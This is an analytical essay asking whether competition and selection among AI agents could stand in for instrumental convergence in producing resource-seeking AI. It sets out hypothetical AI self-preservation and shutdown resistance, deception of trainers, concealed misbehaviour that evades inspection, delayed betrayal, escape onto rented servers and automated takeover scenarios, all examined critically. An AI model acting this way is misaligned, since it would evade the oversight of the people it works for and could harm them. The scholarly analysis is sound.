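# Selection among competing AI agents as a substitute for instrumental convergence

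## Two routes from arbitrary goals to resource-seeking

Some researchers fear that a capable AI system could do great harm even if nobody gives it a harmful goal. The best-known argument is about a single machine that plans how to achieve its goal. Whatever that goal is, the machine can do more to achieve it with more computing power and money, and can do nothing once switched off. So it will try to gather resources and keep running, and people may interfere with that.

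Another argument, based on selection, doesn't assume that AI systems plan ahead. When many AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) and the firms behind them compete, those that grow, last and gain resources come to make up most of the population, whatever their goals and whether or not they reason. Both arguments lead to resource-seeking, which is behaviour that gains more compute, money, access or influence than the present task needs, whatever the motive. If the selection argument works, the worry doesn't depend on AI systems being far-sighted planners.

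### A planner with almost any goal

The planning argument combines two claims from *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, so being intelligent does not in itself push an agent towards kindness or wisdom. A very intelligent machine could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or of calculating the digits of pi for ever.

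Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only what is possible, so it leaves open which goals real systems will have and how hard it would be to give them the goals people want.

Bostrom compares artificial minds with aliens to show how strange such minds could be. An intelligent alien would presumably have evolved, so it would not be very surprising if it cared about food, injury, offspring or its reputation. An artificial mind need not care about any of these. The selection argument challenges this comparison because it treats AI systems as evolving too.

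Instrumental convergence is the claim that planners with very different final goals will pursue the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued for such common tendencies in *The Basic AI Drives*. He illustrated them with a chess-playing robot in a 2008 talk, published as a transcript in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). The robot can't play chess while it is off, so by its own standard being switched off is among the worst things that can happen. More computing power would improve its moves, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. Its goal gives no weight to whose computers or money it takes. Omohundro therefore expects a carelessly designed chess robot to resist being unplugged, break into other machines and copy itself there. Designers may be able to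 counteract these default tendencies.

Bostrom lists five convergent means: staying in existence, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. A modest goal is a weaker safeguard against resource-seeking than it looks. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep using resources to check the count, as long as checking doesn't sacrifice anything it cares about.

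### What the argument assumes of each system

For the chess robot to behave in this way, several things have to be true of it:

- It plans. It predicts what its actions will lead to and picks them for their effect on its goal. A program that only reacts to inputs has no use for means.
- It has a long horizon. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with a goal that "extends some way into the future". A system concerned only with its current answer gains nothing by existing tomorrow.
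- Its goal is stable. Gathering resources now pays off only if the later agent spends them on the same thing.

Whether an agent seeks resources also depends on its surroundings. Bostrom notes that gathering and using resources may not be worth the effort for agents that have no easy way to do so, and that the same may hold for agents facing rivals of similar power. If the rivals have already taken everything within reach, a latecomer has nothing to expand into. The planning argument is therefore strongest for a single superintelligence without serious opposition. Competition, which the selection argument relies on, complicates the planning argument.

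Critics have challenged most of these assumptions. On stable goals, *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality does not require an agent to protect its goals. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so it never neglects a necessary means to a goal it currently holds. Actual systems may still protect their goals, even if rationality does not require it. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) cites tests in which larger language models had more coherent preferences than smaller ones and were more opposed to having their values changed.

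Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to inferring that an agent will do something from the fact that it would help the agent achieve its goals. Money would help almost anyone, yet few people would rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about other things. Thorstad points out that an argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a much stronger claim than that they would want some power.

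Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* tests the thesis most directly. It assumes the orthogonality thesis and gives an imaginary superintelligence, Sia, random desires. Each way the world could go gets a random score, independent of the others and with the same average. Sia then picks the act with the highest expected score. She is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts, so random desires favour seizing a power station exactly as often as they favour leaving it alone.

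Small biases appear once there are three or more options. An act with a nearly certain result takes its expected score from one world, while an act with many possible results averages over many, so the certain act more often comes out best (and more often worst). In Gallow's example, the three options have about a 38, 33 and 29 per cent chance of coming out best. Gallow also finds that Sia will lean towards keeping her present desires, at least in many simple decisions, and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources. A Sia who wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding anything. And if each round of Russian roulette she survives brings another choice, while the safe option ends the game, her bias towards later choices can favour playing.

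How much Gallow's result weakens the case for instrumental convergence depends on the assumption that an AI system's desires are random. Gallow grants this assumption for the sake of argument, but developers don't choose a system's goals at random. An agent that a firm has trained to run a long, open-ended project may well have goals that money and compute would help it achieve. Gallow's result does rule out concluding that an agent will seek resources just because it is rational and we don't know its goals.

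Mathematical results on the other side face a related difficulty, because they depend on how finely the modeller divides up the outcomes. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, for most ways of shuffling rewards among outcomes, the best policy keeps options open, which shutdown would close. Thorstad replies by replacing the single "off" state with a large network of harmless states, in which the machine does things like count sheep and from which it never returns. By the same theorem, most agents would then enter the network.

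### Selection among agents that do not plan

Selection is change in a population that comes about because some variants last longer or leave more copies than others, for reasons connected with their traits. The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, boiled Darwin's theory down to three conditions, in what Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, considers perhaps its most cited summary:

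1. Variation: the members of a population differ in their traits.
2. Differences in fitness: members with different traits survive and reproduce at different rates. Fitness is the rate at which a variant persists and leaves copies, compared with its rivals. It implies nothing about merit.
3. Heredity: parents and offspring are alike in how much they contribute to later generations. Lewontin's later wording, and the more useful one for AI, is that offspring resemble their parents in their traits.

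Lewontin's conditions do not mention genes. He says explicitly that cultural inheritance would do as well, and that the conditions can apply to molecules or to whole populations. The conditions also do not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster, although neither takes anything from the other. Similarly, an AI agent could become very common because it is easy to copy, without ever depriving anyone of resources.

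However, a population can meet the three conditions and still not change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a case, due to the philosopher Samir Okasha, in which parents with some trait tend to have more offspring, and offspring tend to resemble their parents. The population stays the same because the parents with many offspring are not the ones whose offspring resemble them. The Price equation makes the requirement exact by splitting the change in a population's average trait into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect inheritance.

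For an AI case, suppose a large company has two programs, A and B, that sort invoices. Neither models its own future. A stops when an administrator closes it. B contains an old line of setup code that restarts it, and several departments have built tools that read its output, so removing it takes a round of meetings. Every quarter the administrators clear out old software, removing a fifth of the copies of A but only a tenth of the copies of B. When staff need a new copy, they clone whichever program is still running. The ratio of B to A therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, each quarter. If the two start out equally common, B outnumbers A by more than ten to one after five years.

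B was harder to remove than A because of a difference that cloning passed on, not because it tried to survive. This is still far from the chess robot, because the clear-outs only changed the shares of two existing programs (one-step sorting). For agents to develop elaborate ways of getting money or access, selection would have to repeat over many generations while new variants kept appearing (cumulative selection).

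Another limit, which Omohundro observed, is that economic competition and evolution can act only on weaknesses that rivals are exploiting now, whereas a machine that examines itself can guard against threats nobody has made yet. B is well protected against the quarterly clear-out, but if the company one day cuts the power to the building, B shuts down along with A.

### The selection argument in steps

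Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, present the two arguments as separate answers to the same reassurance, namely that machines did not evolve and so will lack the drive for dominance that evolved creatures have. Instrumental convergence answers that a planner needs no evolved drives. The selection argument, which Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, defends at length, answers that AI systems will evolve as well. In general form it runs:

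1. AI agents differ in traits that affect how long they last, how widely they spread and what resources they gain.
2. Later agents resemble the agents they derive from in these traits.
3. In the environments where AI agents operate, those that seek resources and are hard to remove have higher fitness than those that do not.
4. Nothing else, such as screening by developers or regulation, removes these traits as fast as selection spreads them.
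5. The process runs for long enough to change the population.
6. Therefore resource-seeking and persistence become common among AI agents, whatever their final goals and whether or not they plan.

Premises 1 and 2 are Lewontin's variation and heredity. Premise 3 is stronger than his remaining condition, which requires that fitness differ but doesn't specify which traits increase it. If the staff in the invoice example had cloned whichever program made the fewest errors, accuracy could have spread instead. So premise 3 is an empirical claim about particular environments, and it could hold in some markets but not others. Premise 4 is also empirical.

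The two arguments therefore have different weak points. Doubts about stable goals or long horizons do not weaken the selection argument, since B has neither. But selection cannot act on a lone superintelligence with no rivals, variants or descendants, which is the best case for the planning argument.

### What selection might narrow

The orthogonality thesis permits an enormous range of goals. The claim that selection would narrow this range could mean several things, the mildest being that selection narrows only behaviour. For example, an agent that calculates pi and another that makes paperclips might both hoard compute after enough competition, while their final goals stay the same. The conclusion in step 6 requires only this mildest version.

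Selection could go further and narrow agents' final goals. Agents that want to finish a job and shut down might disappear, leaving only agents whose goals can never be completed or that value growth for its own sake. The minds that exist would then cover a small part of what is possible. Even this would not refute the orthogonality thesis, which is about possible minds.

Lastly, selection might change each goal's share of influence. The pi-calculator and the paperclip-maker could both survive with their goals unchanged, while one of them controls nine-tenths of the world's compute. A count of surviving goals would not show this imbalance, though it may be what matters most to people living alongside these agents.

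Evidence that agents' behaviour has narrowed is often weak evidence that their final goals have narrowed. Suppose instrumental convergence held perfectly, so that every agent gathered resources equally well whatever its final goal. Final goals would then make no difference to fitness, so selection could not sort agents by them, and the goals would stay as varied as before even though the agents all behaved alike.

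### Training, choosing and open competition

The word "selection" also covers processes that work differently, such as training a single model. A training algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better, which doesn't require a population of rivals leaving copies. Training can still produce goals that nobody specified. Pierucci and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained agents on levels of the video game CoinRun where the coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agents ran skilfully to the end of the level and ignored the coin. Such training produces variation for selection to act on, and a model can come out of it seeking resources without having outcompeted any rivals.

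Another process is choice by developers and buyers. A laboratory builds its next system from the version it likes best, and customers drop products that annoy them. This is selection in the strict sense, and it may be called a breeder setting because people decide which systems to copy and by what standard. Boudry and Friederich argue that even ruthless market competition of this sort need not favour selfish systems, because the people choosing can look ahead and may well want docile ones. The worry is that people can choose only on the basis of what they notice. For example, the invoice company ended up with a program that was hard to remove, though nobody there wanted one.

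In an ecosystem setting, where copies compete openly, AI systems spread without human approval and the environment determines which of them last. If a copy of B escaped onto rented servers and earned enough to pay for them, its fitness would depend on paying the rent rather than on any administrator's preferences. Boudry and Friederich accept that superintelligent systems that reproduced on their own and competed in this way could be a grave danger.

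## The argument as its proponents state it

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in "Darwin among the Machines", a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were evolving much as animals had and would one day rule humanity. Hendrycks gives the longest modern version of the argument. He claims that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are right, the most influential AI agents will be selfish. Even if some developers built kinder agents, others would build less kind ones that outcompete them.

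### Selfishness without intent

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps the agent's own information to spread, often to the detriment of others, and altruistic if it helps someone else's information to spread. "Information" covers genes, program code and anything else that later versions inherit. For example, the lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, which makes the mothers readier to mate again. Neither animal needs to understand what its behaviour achieves. Hendrycks writes that, in the same sense, an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly.

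This definition of selfishness suits an argument that must hold even if agents don't plan, but it makes part of the conclusion nearly true by definition. Agents with the traits that spread best are good at spreading their information, whatever those traits are. A word processor that put typists out of work would count as selfish, however much its users liked it. So the claim worth arguing about is that AI agents will spread at people's expense in ways that do serious harm.

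Hendrycks also sometimes moves from claims about behaviour to claims about motive. His introduction says that selfish agents "will have no motivation to cooperate with humans". That doesn't follow from the definition of selfishness. A devoted assistant that became popular and drove out its rivals would count as selfish, because it would be spreading its information at their expense, but it could still be fully cooperative with humans.

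### How AI agents would meet the conditions

On variation, Hendrycks expects many AI agents rather than a single one that goes from incompetent to all-powerful overnight. Armies, companies and private users want different things, so they will adapt their agents differently. They will also set different limits. For example, a company might forbid its agent to break the law, while a less scrupulous competitor only tells its agent not to get caught. Variety is also useful because several AI systems together usually give more accurate answers than one. These are good reasons to expect variety in general, but selection for resource-seeking requires agents to differ in how much they seek resources. Agents with many different specialities could still all react to a shutdown order in the same way.

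Hendrycks calls heredity "retention" and argues that it does not require reproduction. An idea can pass from teacher to student without anything like a chromosome, and the student's version need not be exact. The Price equation requires only that successive versions be similar. AI developers produce this similarity when they copy a model or modify an old one, and agents could produce it by imitating other agents or designing new ones. Even a model trained from scratch resembles its predecessors, because developers reuse network designs, data and training environments. Fast progress does not prevent retention, because each version has to resemble only the one just before it, and a fast-changing population goes through more generations in a year.

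Hendrycks is right that reproduction isn't necessary, but "similar" is a weak requirement. Reused data might pass on skill at programming much more reliably than a habit of hoarding compute. In an appendix he gives a stricter version of the conditions, taken from Godfrey-Smith, in which later versions must retain the variation "without developmental bias". Roughly, this means that the process of making new versions must not systematically push the trait up or down, and safety training is such a push. Suppose customers favour agents that hoard compute, because those agents work faster, but the developer trains each new version to hoard less than the last. Hoarding can then decline even though selection favours it. The looser wording in Hendrycks's main text obscures this possibility, which premise 4 of the general argument has to rule out.

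The last condition is that variants differ in fitness. Here Hendrycks treats AI agents as products. Suppliers keep improving whatever sells, and rivals copy it, as other companies copied TikTok's short clips. He also argues from history that the fittest AI systems have had fewer and fewer safety properties, as developers gave up some understanding and control at each step in return for performance. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero taught itself chess by playing against itself, and nobody could inspect its reasoning in the same way. Large language models then turned out to have abilities their developers had neither predicted nor wanted.

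This is decent evidence that people can choose performance over safety when the two conflict. It is much weaker evidence about resource-seeking, since neither Deep Blue nor AlphaZero sought resources. It also concerns people choosing between methods of building AI, which is quite different from agents competing to persist.

Because the three conditions guarantee natural selection, Hendrycks concludes that the only open question is how intense it will be. The direction of selection is also open. Hendrycks lists ten things that evolve, including legal systems, which he thinks tend to survive if they are fair and efficient, and car designs, which sell better if they are reliable or economical. He does not think that all of these endanger people, since a car design is not an agent and a political party cannot exist without humans. But the list shows why premise 3 of the general argument needs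 its own evidence, because a population can meet all three conditions and become fairer or more reliable as a result.

### The traits Hendrycks expects to spread

Eyes, teeth and camouflage each evolved several times in separate branches of life. Hendrycks suggests that AI agents might converge in a similar way on four traits:

- Usefulness. People adopt agents that help them.
- Apparent usefulness. Trainers reward answers that they believe to be true. If a model knows more than they do, this teaches it to tell them what they expect to hear and to leave out inconvenient facts.
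- Self-preservation. An agent that is awkward to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.
- Power-seeking. An agent with more influence and resources does its creator's work better, so more people use it. It might also pressure its users into keeping it.

The first trait can work against the third, as Hendrycks's example of web browsers shows. Microsoft prevented users from removing Internet Explorer, and some websites required it. This delayed its decline, but users left for a more useful rival when it became slow and insecure and failed to display many pages properly. Microsoft issued the final version in 2022. Which trait matters more will depend on how easily customers can switch, and an agent that runs a hospital's records is harder to replace than a browser.

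Power-seeking has a similar trade-off. Hendrycks illustrates its benefits with an agent that will break the law when it can do so undetected. This agent has every option that a law-abiding agent has, and more, so it should do at least as well. That would be true of an agent working alone, but in business other people decide whether to deal with it, and an agent known to cheat when nobody is looking may find few partners. Whether the extra options are worth the lost trust depends on how well outsiders can tell the two kinds of agent apart.

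### Why cooperation might not protect people

Evolution has also produced a good deal of altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for group members that have failed to feed, and worker ants spend their lives raising others' offspring. Hendrycks asks whether the mechanisms that produced this behaviour could make AI agents kind to humans, and he thinks the main ones would fail or backfire.

In reciprocity, an animal or person helps another and gets help back, either from the one it helped or from others who know its reputation. This can make even selfish agents cooperate, but only while each side has something to offer. Hendrycks points out that people rarely cooperate with ravens. He expects that once AI agents are far more capable than any human, they will gain little from helping people and much from helping one another.

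Kin selection favours helping relatives, who are likely to carry the same tendency to help. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, such help spreads when the relatedness between helper and recipient is greater than the cost of the help divided by its benefit. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it.) Hendrycks observes that people are more closely related to cows than to AI systems, and would not want AI systems to treat them as people treat cows. Hamilton's rule depends on whether the recipient is especially likely to carry the trait that makes the helper help, not on broader similarities such as those language models gain by learning from human writing. Two copies of the same model meet this condition almost perfectly, unlike a model and its user. Kin selection would therefore tend to make copies loyal to each other.

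Finally, group selection favours groups whose members cooperate. Hendrycks argues that a mixed group of humans and AI agents would win only if the humans added something; otherwise the AI agents would do better by breaking away. Group selection can also worsen relations between groups, as with chimpanzees that are generous within their troop but vicious towards other troops.

Hendrycks argues that reciprocity, group selection and trade all fail because people will eventually have nothing to offer. Economists usually reply that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything, because each can concentrate on what it does relatively well. He answers that working with slow humans and following their rules would put AI agents at a disadvantage that could outweigh the gain. That is possible, but it would happen at a late stage. Before then, AI agents need people to build data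 centres, pay for electricity and sign contracts, and many generations of selection would take place while helping people still benefited the agents. Hendrycks's argument gives little reason to expect agents to become hostile during that period, though it gives more reason to doubt that they would stay helpful afterwards.

### Taking the planner out

Hendrycks explains self-preservation in two ways. In a fictional story about how AI development might go wrong, many agents acquire it because "their ability to achieve their goals depends on continuing to function". Omohundro's chess robot example uses the same reasoning. Later, when discussing fitness, Hendrycks explains self-preservation without mentioning the agent's goals. He compares an AI that is easy to deactivate with one that a company has built into its daily operations. The company is more likely to deactivate the first, so the second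 remains.

In lecture slides, Hendrycks describes self-preservation, deception and power-seeking as "instrumentally useful for information propagation". This conflates traits that an agent adopts as a means to its goals with traits that spread because they help it propagate. The liver fluke's trick helps it propagate, but the fluke isn't trying to propagate anything. If the selection argument is to replace instrumental convergence, it can rely only on the second kind of explanation. Some of Hendrycks's conclusions hold up better than others under this restriction.

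Selection still produces self-preservation, in the form of agents that are hard to remove, but Omohundro observed that it prepares them only for threats that are already present. Hendrycks imagines an agent persuading its operators that an off-switch makes it less reliable. An agent without foresight might make the same argument if earlier versions had found it by chance and lasted longer as a result.

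Selection among competing agents partly supports the prediction that AI agents will seek power. Resources improve an agent's work, and better work attracts users, even if the agent doesn't notice this. But the explanation still assumes that resources are useful for a wide range of tasks, which is a large part of what instrumental convergence assumes. In Gallow's example, Sia wants only to deliver a quart of milk quickly, so hoarding resources would waste time. A delivery agent that hoarded servers before setting out would lose its customers for the same reason.

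Hendrycks argues that people will be less likely to switch off the few agents that can hide their bad behaviour, so hiding it will become more common. This gives those agents an advantage over agents that misbehave openly, but not over agents that behave well, which pass the same inspections. Concealed misbehaviour will displace good behaviour only if the extra copies it brings outnumber those lost when offenders are caught. Suppose it brings an agent 10 per cent more copies each round. If inspectors catch and delete one secret offender in 20, the offenders gain on the honest agents by a factor of 1.10 × 0.95, or about 1.045, every round. If the inspectors catch one in ten, the factor is 0.99 and the offenders slowly die out.

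No agent in this example has to plan. A cuckoo's egg deceives other birds without planning to. Hendrycks also mentions the software that Volkswagen installed to reduce its cars' emissions during official tests. The software followed fixed instructions, though the engineers who wrote them had planned. So selection alone can produce agents that behave well in tests and badly elsewhere, if the reward for bad behaviour is large enough and inspection is weak enough.

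Selection cannot so easily produce an agent that behaves well for years and turns on people once it has enough power to win, though Hendrycks suggests that an agent could wait in this way. Selection favors traits that have already helped earlier agents spread, and no earlier agent has profited from a successful takeover. An agent that waits for an event that has never happened needs either foresight or a tendency that arose for some other reason. Many people imagine an AI catastrophe happening through this kind of delayed betrayal, so the difficulty seriously weakens the selection argument.

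Selection also changes how much resource-seeking to expect. Hendrycks contrasts his view with the idea that an agent would pursue its objective without limit. An AI obsessed with making paperclips would do badly among rivals without that obsession, and gathering too much power can reduce an agent's fitness. Selection therefore predicts resource-seeking up to the point where it stops improving an agent's fitness. That may be a great deal, but Thorstad's objection still applies, because a further argument is needed to show that this much resource-seeking would permanently disempower humanity.

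Hendrycks also makes a bolder claim, which he calls fitness convergence and offers in place of instrumental convergence. AI agents that can edit their own code might change themselves to value fitness directly, and agents that valued anything else would lose to them, until every other value disappeared. If agents don't deliberately rewrite their values, selection could still favour behaviour that looks like caring about fitness, but it is less clear that agents would come to want fitness for its own sake. But a far-sighted agent that wanted to make paperclips could compete as hard now as one that valued fitness, and make its paperclips later. If it competed equally well, selection could not remove it. Fitness convergence therefore holds only if instrumental convergence is incomplete, so that agents with other goals still compete less well.

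### Influence-seeking patterns

Hendrycks's selection acts mainly on agents already in use. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano begins earlier, inside training. Some patterns tend to expand their own influence, and his examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern exists it can come to dominate a large system, unless competition or a deliberate effort holds it back. (Competition appears here as a possible check on influence-seeking, whereas for Hendrycks it is the main cause.)

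Machine learning tries out enormous numbers of policies, or ways of turning inputs into actions, and refines those that score well. Christiano expects some of these policies to eventually understand the world well enough to pursue goals. A policy that sought influence would then score well in training, because scoring well is a good way to obtain influence. Training would not remove it, and the developer would deploy it along with the policies that simply do what people want.

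He says he does not know how often this would happen. He worries because many different goals lead to influence-seeking, while the goal developers intend is a narrow target. He also sees reason for reassurance, because training changes successful policies gradually. A policy might learn to do roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to help its score. But if its idea of the goal was still imperfect at that point, a little more influence-seeking could improve its score just as much as a better idea of the goal.

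Christiano's argument depends on instrumental convergence for both its mechanism and its main reason for worry. An influence-seeking policy survives training because it reasons that a high score will help it later, and such policies may be common because influence is useful for so many goals. Without this reasoning, the argument does not explain why training would produce these policies. A simpler policy could still acquire the habit of grabbing resources if its training tasks rewarded that habit directly, but the cause would then be the developer's choice of tasks.

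Christiano's account of what happens after training relies more on selection. If people give more influence to systems that seem nice, they reward seeming nice. Any automated "immune system" that people build against influence-seekers is under the same pressure, and it works only while it can outthink them. He thinks this holds whether the search happens in a single computer or across an economy where engineers tinker with automated companies. A system that seemed nice but had no plans could spread in this way. The catastrophe he fears comes later, when automated systems could survive a general breakdown and people could not recover from one. At that point the influence-seekers stop behaving as intended, because their incentives have changed. Only a system that responds to its prospects would do that, so planning is essential to the end of his account as well as the beginning. Selection helps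 to explain how the systems become widespread in between.

### Processes that do not depend on particular agents

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch focuses less on any one system's goals than on processes that continue whichever agents perform the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the group keeps going and the straggler catches up. The people at the front may change several times, but the group still arrives.

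In Critch's main story, about a "production web", companies adopt software that automates management, and those that don't fall behind. The mostly automated companies trade with each other faster and faster, until they no longer need human workers or customers. In a second version, engineers lose their jobs before managers do. In a third, banks automate to avoid losing business to digital currencies, and countries with strict regulations either loosen them or lose ground to countries with looser ones. In every version, the companies end up using up resources that humans need but machines do not, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

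According to Critch, competitive pressure to produce keeps the outcome the same. It works like a control loop, because whatever slows production tends to be displaced. He warns against treating the process as an agent. He also thinks that making each AI system safe would not be enough, since the pressure would remain, so people would need to make the competition less intense.

Critch's argument depends less on the motives of individual AI systems than Hendrycks's or Christiano's does, but it is only partly about selection. Much of the foresight it relies on comes from the people around the AI systems rather than from the systems themselves. The straggler returns to the group because she wants dinner, the manager buys the software because she can see that her rivals will overtake her, and the government relaxes its rules to attract business. Selection in the strict sense happens when companies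 that failed to automate shrink or close and others like the successful ones take their place. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubts that corporations copy themselves faithfully enough to evolve in this way.

The step from automation to extinction is also harder to establish than the step from competition to automation. A fully automated company could be as efficient as any other and still spend its profits as its human shareholders wished. Pressure to produce would eliminate it only if serving people put it at a disadvantage. That could happen, since a company that pays dividends has less to invest than one that keeps everything, and a company that leaves farmland alone has fewer sites for factories. Critch's conclusion depends on how large these costs are and whether laws impose them equally on every company.

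His fastest version explicitly relies on AI planning again. The competitors are automated organisations that trade in a digital currency. Within a week, most of them realise that better bargaining software would earn them more, and they acquire computing power to develop it. They leak news selectively and give homeowners cars and yachts to discourage opposition. Three of them divide up the Earth to avoid a conflict. These organisations are instrumental reasoners of just the kind Omohundro described. Without them, competition can still push people out of one job after another, but it no longer explains why the automated economy would defend itself so skilfully when people tried to stop it.

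### Cowen's objection

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen (2023) complains that Hendrycks's paper contains no model. Evolutionary biology and economics are both full of models, Cowen writes, so someone who puts the chance of doom above 80 per cent ought to have built one. He is also unimpressed by Hendrycks's anecdotes, such as the dog that pushed children into the Seine to earn steaks for rescuing them, and the Indians who bred cobras to collect a bounty, a story he thinks is probably false.

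Cowen wants a model to include two things, the first of which is human choice. At least in the early days, people will copy and recommend the AI systems that please them, as they already preferred GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. Most people don't look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, so it isn't obvious that they would look for it in an AI. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point by comparing AI systems with domesticated animals.

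Hendrycks gives human choice some role. Apparent usefulness is on his list because people choose what pleases them, which is not always good for them. In his appendix he also declines to separate artificial from natural selection, arguing that people under competitive pressure choose whatever keeps them competitive. A company might prefer a scrupulous agent and still buy a ruthless one because its rival has done so. This is a fair point about companies that face ruthless rivals, but it doesn't establish that ruthless agents are better for business. An agent willing to cheat a customer might also cheat its owner, and an owner who knows this has a selfish reason to avoid such an agent. A model could at least make precise the questions of how often what pleases people fails to serve them, and how long people will keep making the choices.

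Cowen also asks for principal-agent contracts, which tie a worker's pay to results because the employer cannot watch all the work. He suggests that people might get ideal results from AI systems that do not mind risk. Systems that dislike risk will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount, and if they shirk completely, people may stop investing in them. This request helps less than the first, because a contract influences only an agent that wants the reward and can anticipate getting it. A bonus would not affect an agent that does not plan, like the invoice program that survived its company's clear-outs. Such an agent would be affected only if people stopped paying for it, which is human selection again.

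Cowen later broadened his demand on the podcast EconTalk, asking for models of AI risk in general. According to the LessWrong post *A basic economics-style model of AI existential risk*, people worried about that risk mostly ignored him. Some thought the verbal case was already simple enough, or that a model has so many adjustable parts that it can support any conclusion. The post's author had shared these doubts but decided to offer a model anyway. In another LessWrong discussion, *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, a commenter describes a simple model in which AI systems become better aligned at first and then rapidly worse, once their skill at deception exceeds people's capacity for oversight. The commenter sent it to Cowen, and the two agreed that it was not actual evidence. One of the main disagreements between Hendrycks and his critics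 is whether deception will overtake oversight.

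## What wild evolution and animal breeding suggest

Cowen and Hendrycks disagree about what would happen if people continued to choose which AI systems to keep. Biologists have some evidence from dogs, cattle and crops, which people have bred selectively for thousands of years, and from bacteria and parasites, which evolve without people choosing which ones reproduce. Philosophers and biologists have been debating which comparison fits AI better, and much of the debate relies on Godfrey-Smith's idea that some populations are more Darwinian than others.

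### Degrees of natural selection

Lewontin's conditions give a yes-or-no answer. Godfrey-Smith objected that summaries of this kind attempt two different tasks, covering every genuine case of natural selection and describing a clear mechanism. In his book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) he places populations along several dimensions instead. O'Connor (2012), in *Peter Godfrey-Smith, Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, lists five:

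- Fidelity of heredity. If offspring resemble their parents too loosely, useful traits dissolve faster than they build up.
- Abundance of variation.
- Competition, meaning how far one member's reproduction comes at the expense of another's.
- Smoothness of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, a small change in a trait makes a small difference to fitness. On a rugged one, a population gets stuck with a mediocre design because every small step away from it is worse.
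- Dependence on intrinsic character. An animal may do well because of the length of its limbs, or only because lightning struck its neighbour.

Populations that score high on all of these are paradigm cases, which can evolve new and useful structures. Those with low scores are marginal cases. They may still change through selection, but there is much less reason to expect them to evolve anything as elaborate as an eye. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends Godfrey-Smith's view that competition to reproduce is a core attribute of paradigm cases, although Lewontin's conditions do not require it.

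A population can also become less Darwinian over time. In a set of reviews of Godfrey-Smith's book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues, 2011), Daniel Dennett gives the cells of the body as a vivid example. They vary and divide, but apart from cancers they no longer compete as their single-celled ancestors did. Whether a cell has descendants in the next generation depends mostly on whether it belongs to the line that makes eggs and sperm, and hardly at all on its own qualities. Godfrey-Smith calls this change "de-Darwinizing". A company that decided centrally how many copies of each AI agent to run might do much the same to its agents, even while competing fiercely with other companies.

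The philosophers Boudry and Friederich use these dimensions to ask how Darwinian AI development is. They find several differences from the paradigm cases. Engineers have some idea of what a change will do, and they often make large changes at once. They also borrow from rival projects, so AI lineages merge as well as branch, unlike most animal lineages. Boudry and Friederich leave open whether new variants will come mainly from copying errors or from designers' deliberate changes. Most computer viruses are only marginal cases of Darwinian evolution because they copy themselves without mutating.

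Boudry and Friederich think that natural selection becomes less effective as lineages mix. But bacteria swap genes constantly and still evolve very well, so copying between competing AI systems seems less reassuring than their argument suggests.

Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* points out that bacteria can acquire antibiotic resistance by copying genes from quite different lineages, without waiting for the right mutation, and that a language model might similarly find and incorporate useful code. Such borrowing makes family trees hard to draw, but it can also help a successful trait spread faster.

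Placing AI on these dimensions raises a more basic difficulty. O'Connor observes that heredity may be faithful for some traits and poor for others, and that an average would hide this. Godfrey-Smith responds by using only rough scores, such as high and low, and treating the scheme as an aid to thinking. The difference between traits matters for AI because skill at programming may carry over to a new model much better than a habit of hoarding compute, and the selection argument depends on high scores for resource-seeking in particular.

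It is also unclear what counts as an individual. A grove of quaking aspens looks like many trees but grows from a single root system. Likewise, a thousand running copies of one model might be a thousand offspring or one large individual. If the developer always replaces all the copies together, it seems better to count them as one individual, and there is little selection among them.

### What breeders select

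Boudry and Friederich think the most important dimension is how far intelligent agents direct the process. People can direct it by designing new variants or by choosing among them, and choosing matters more. Even if the variants arise at random, whoever picks the survivors greatly influences what evolves.

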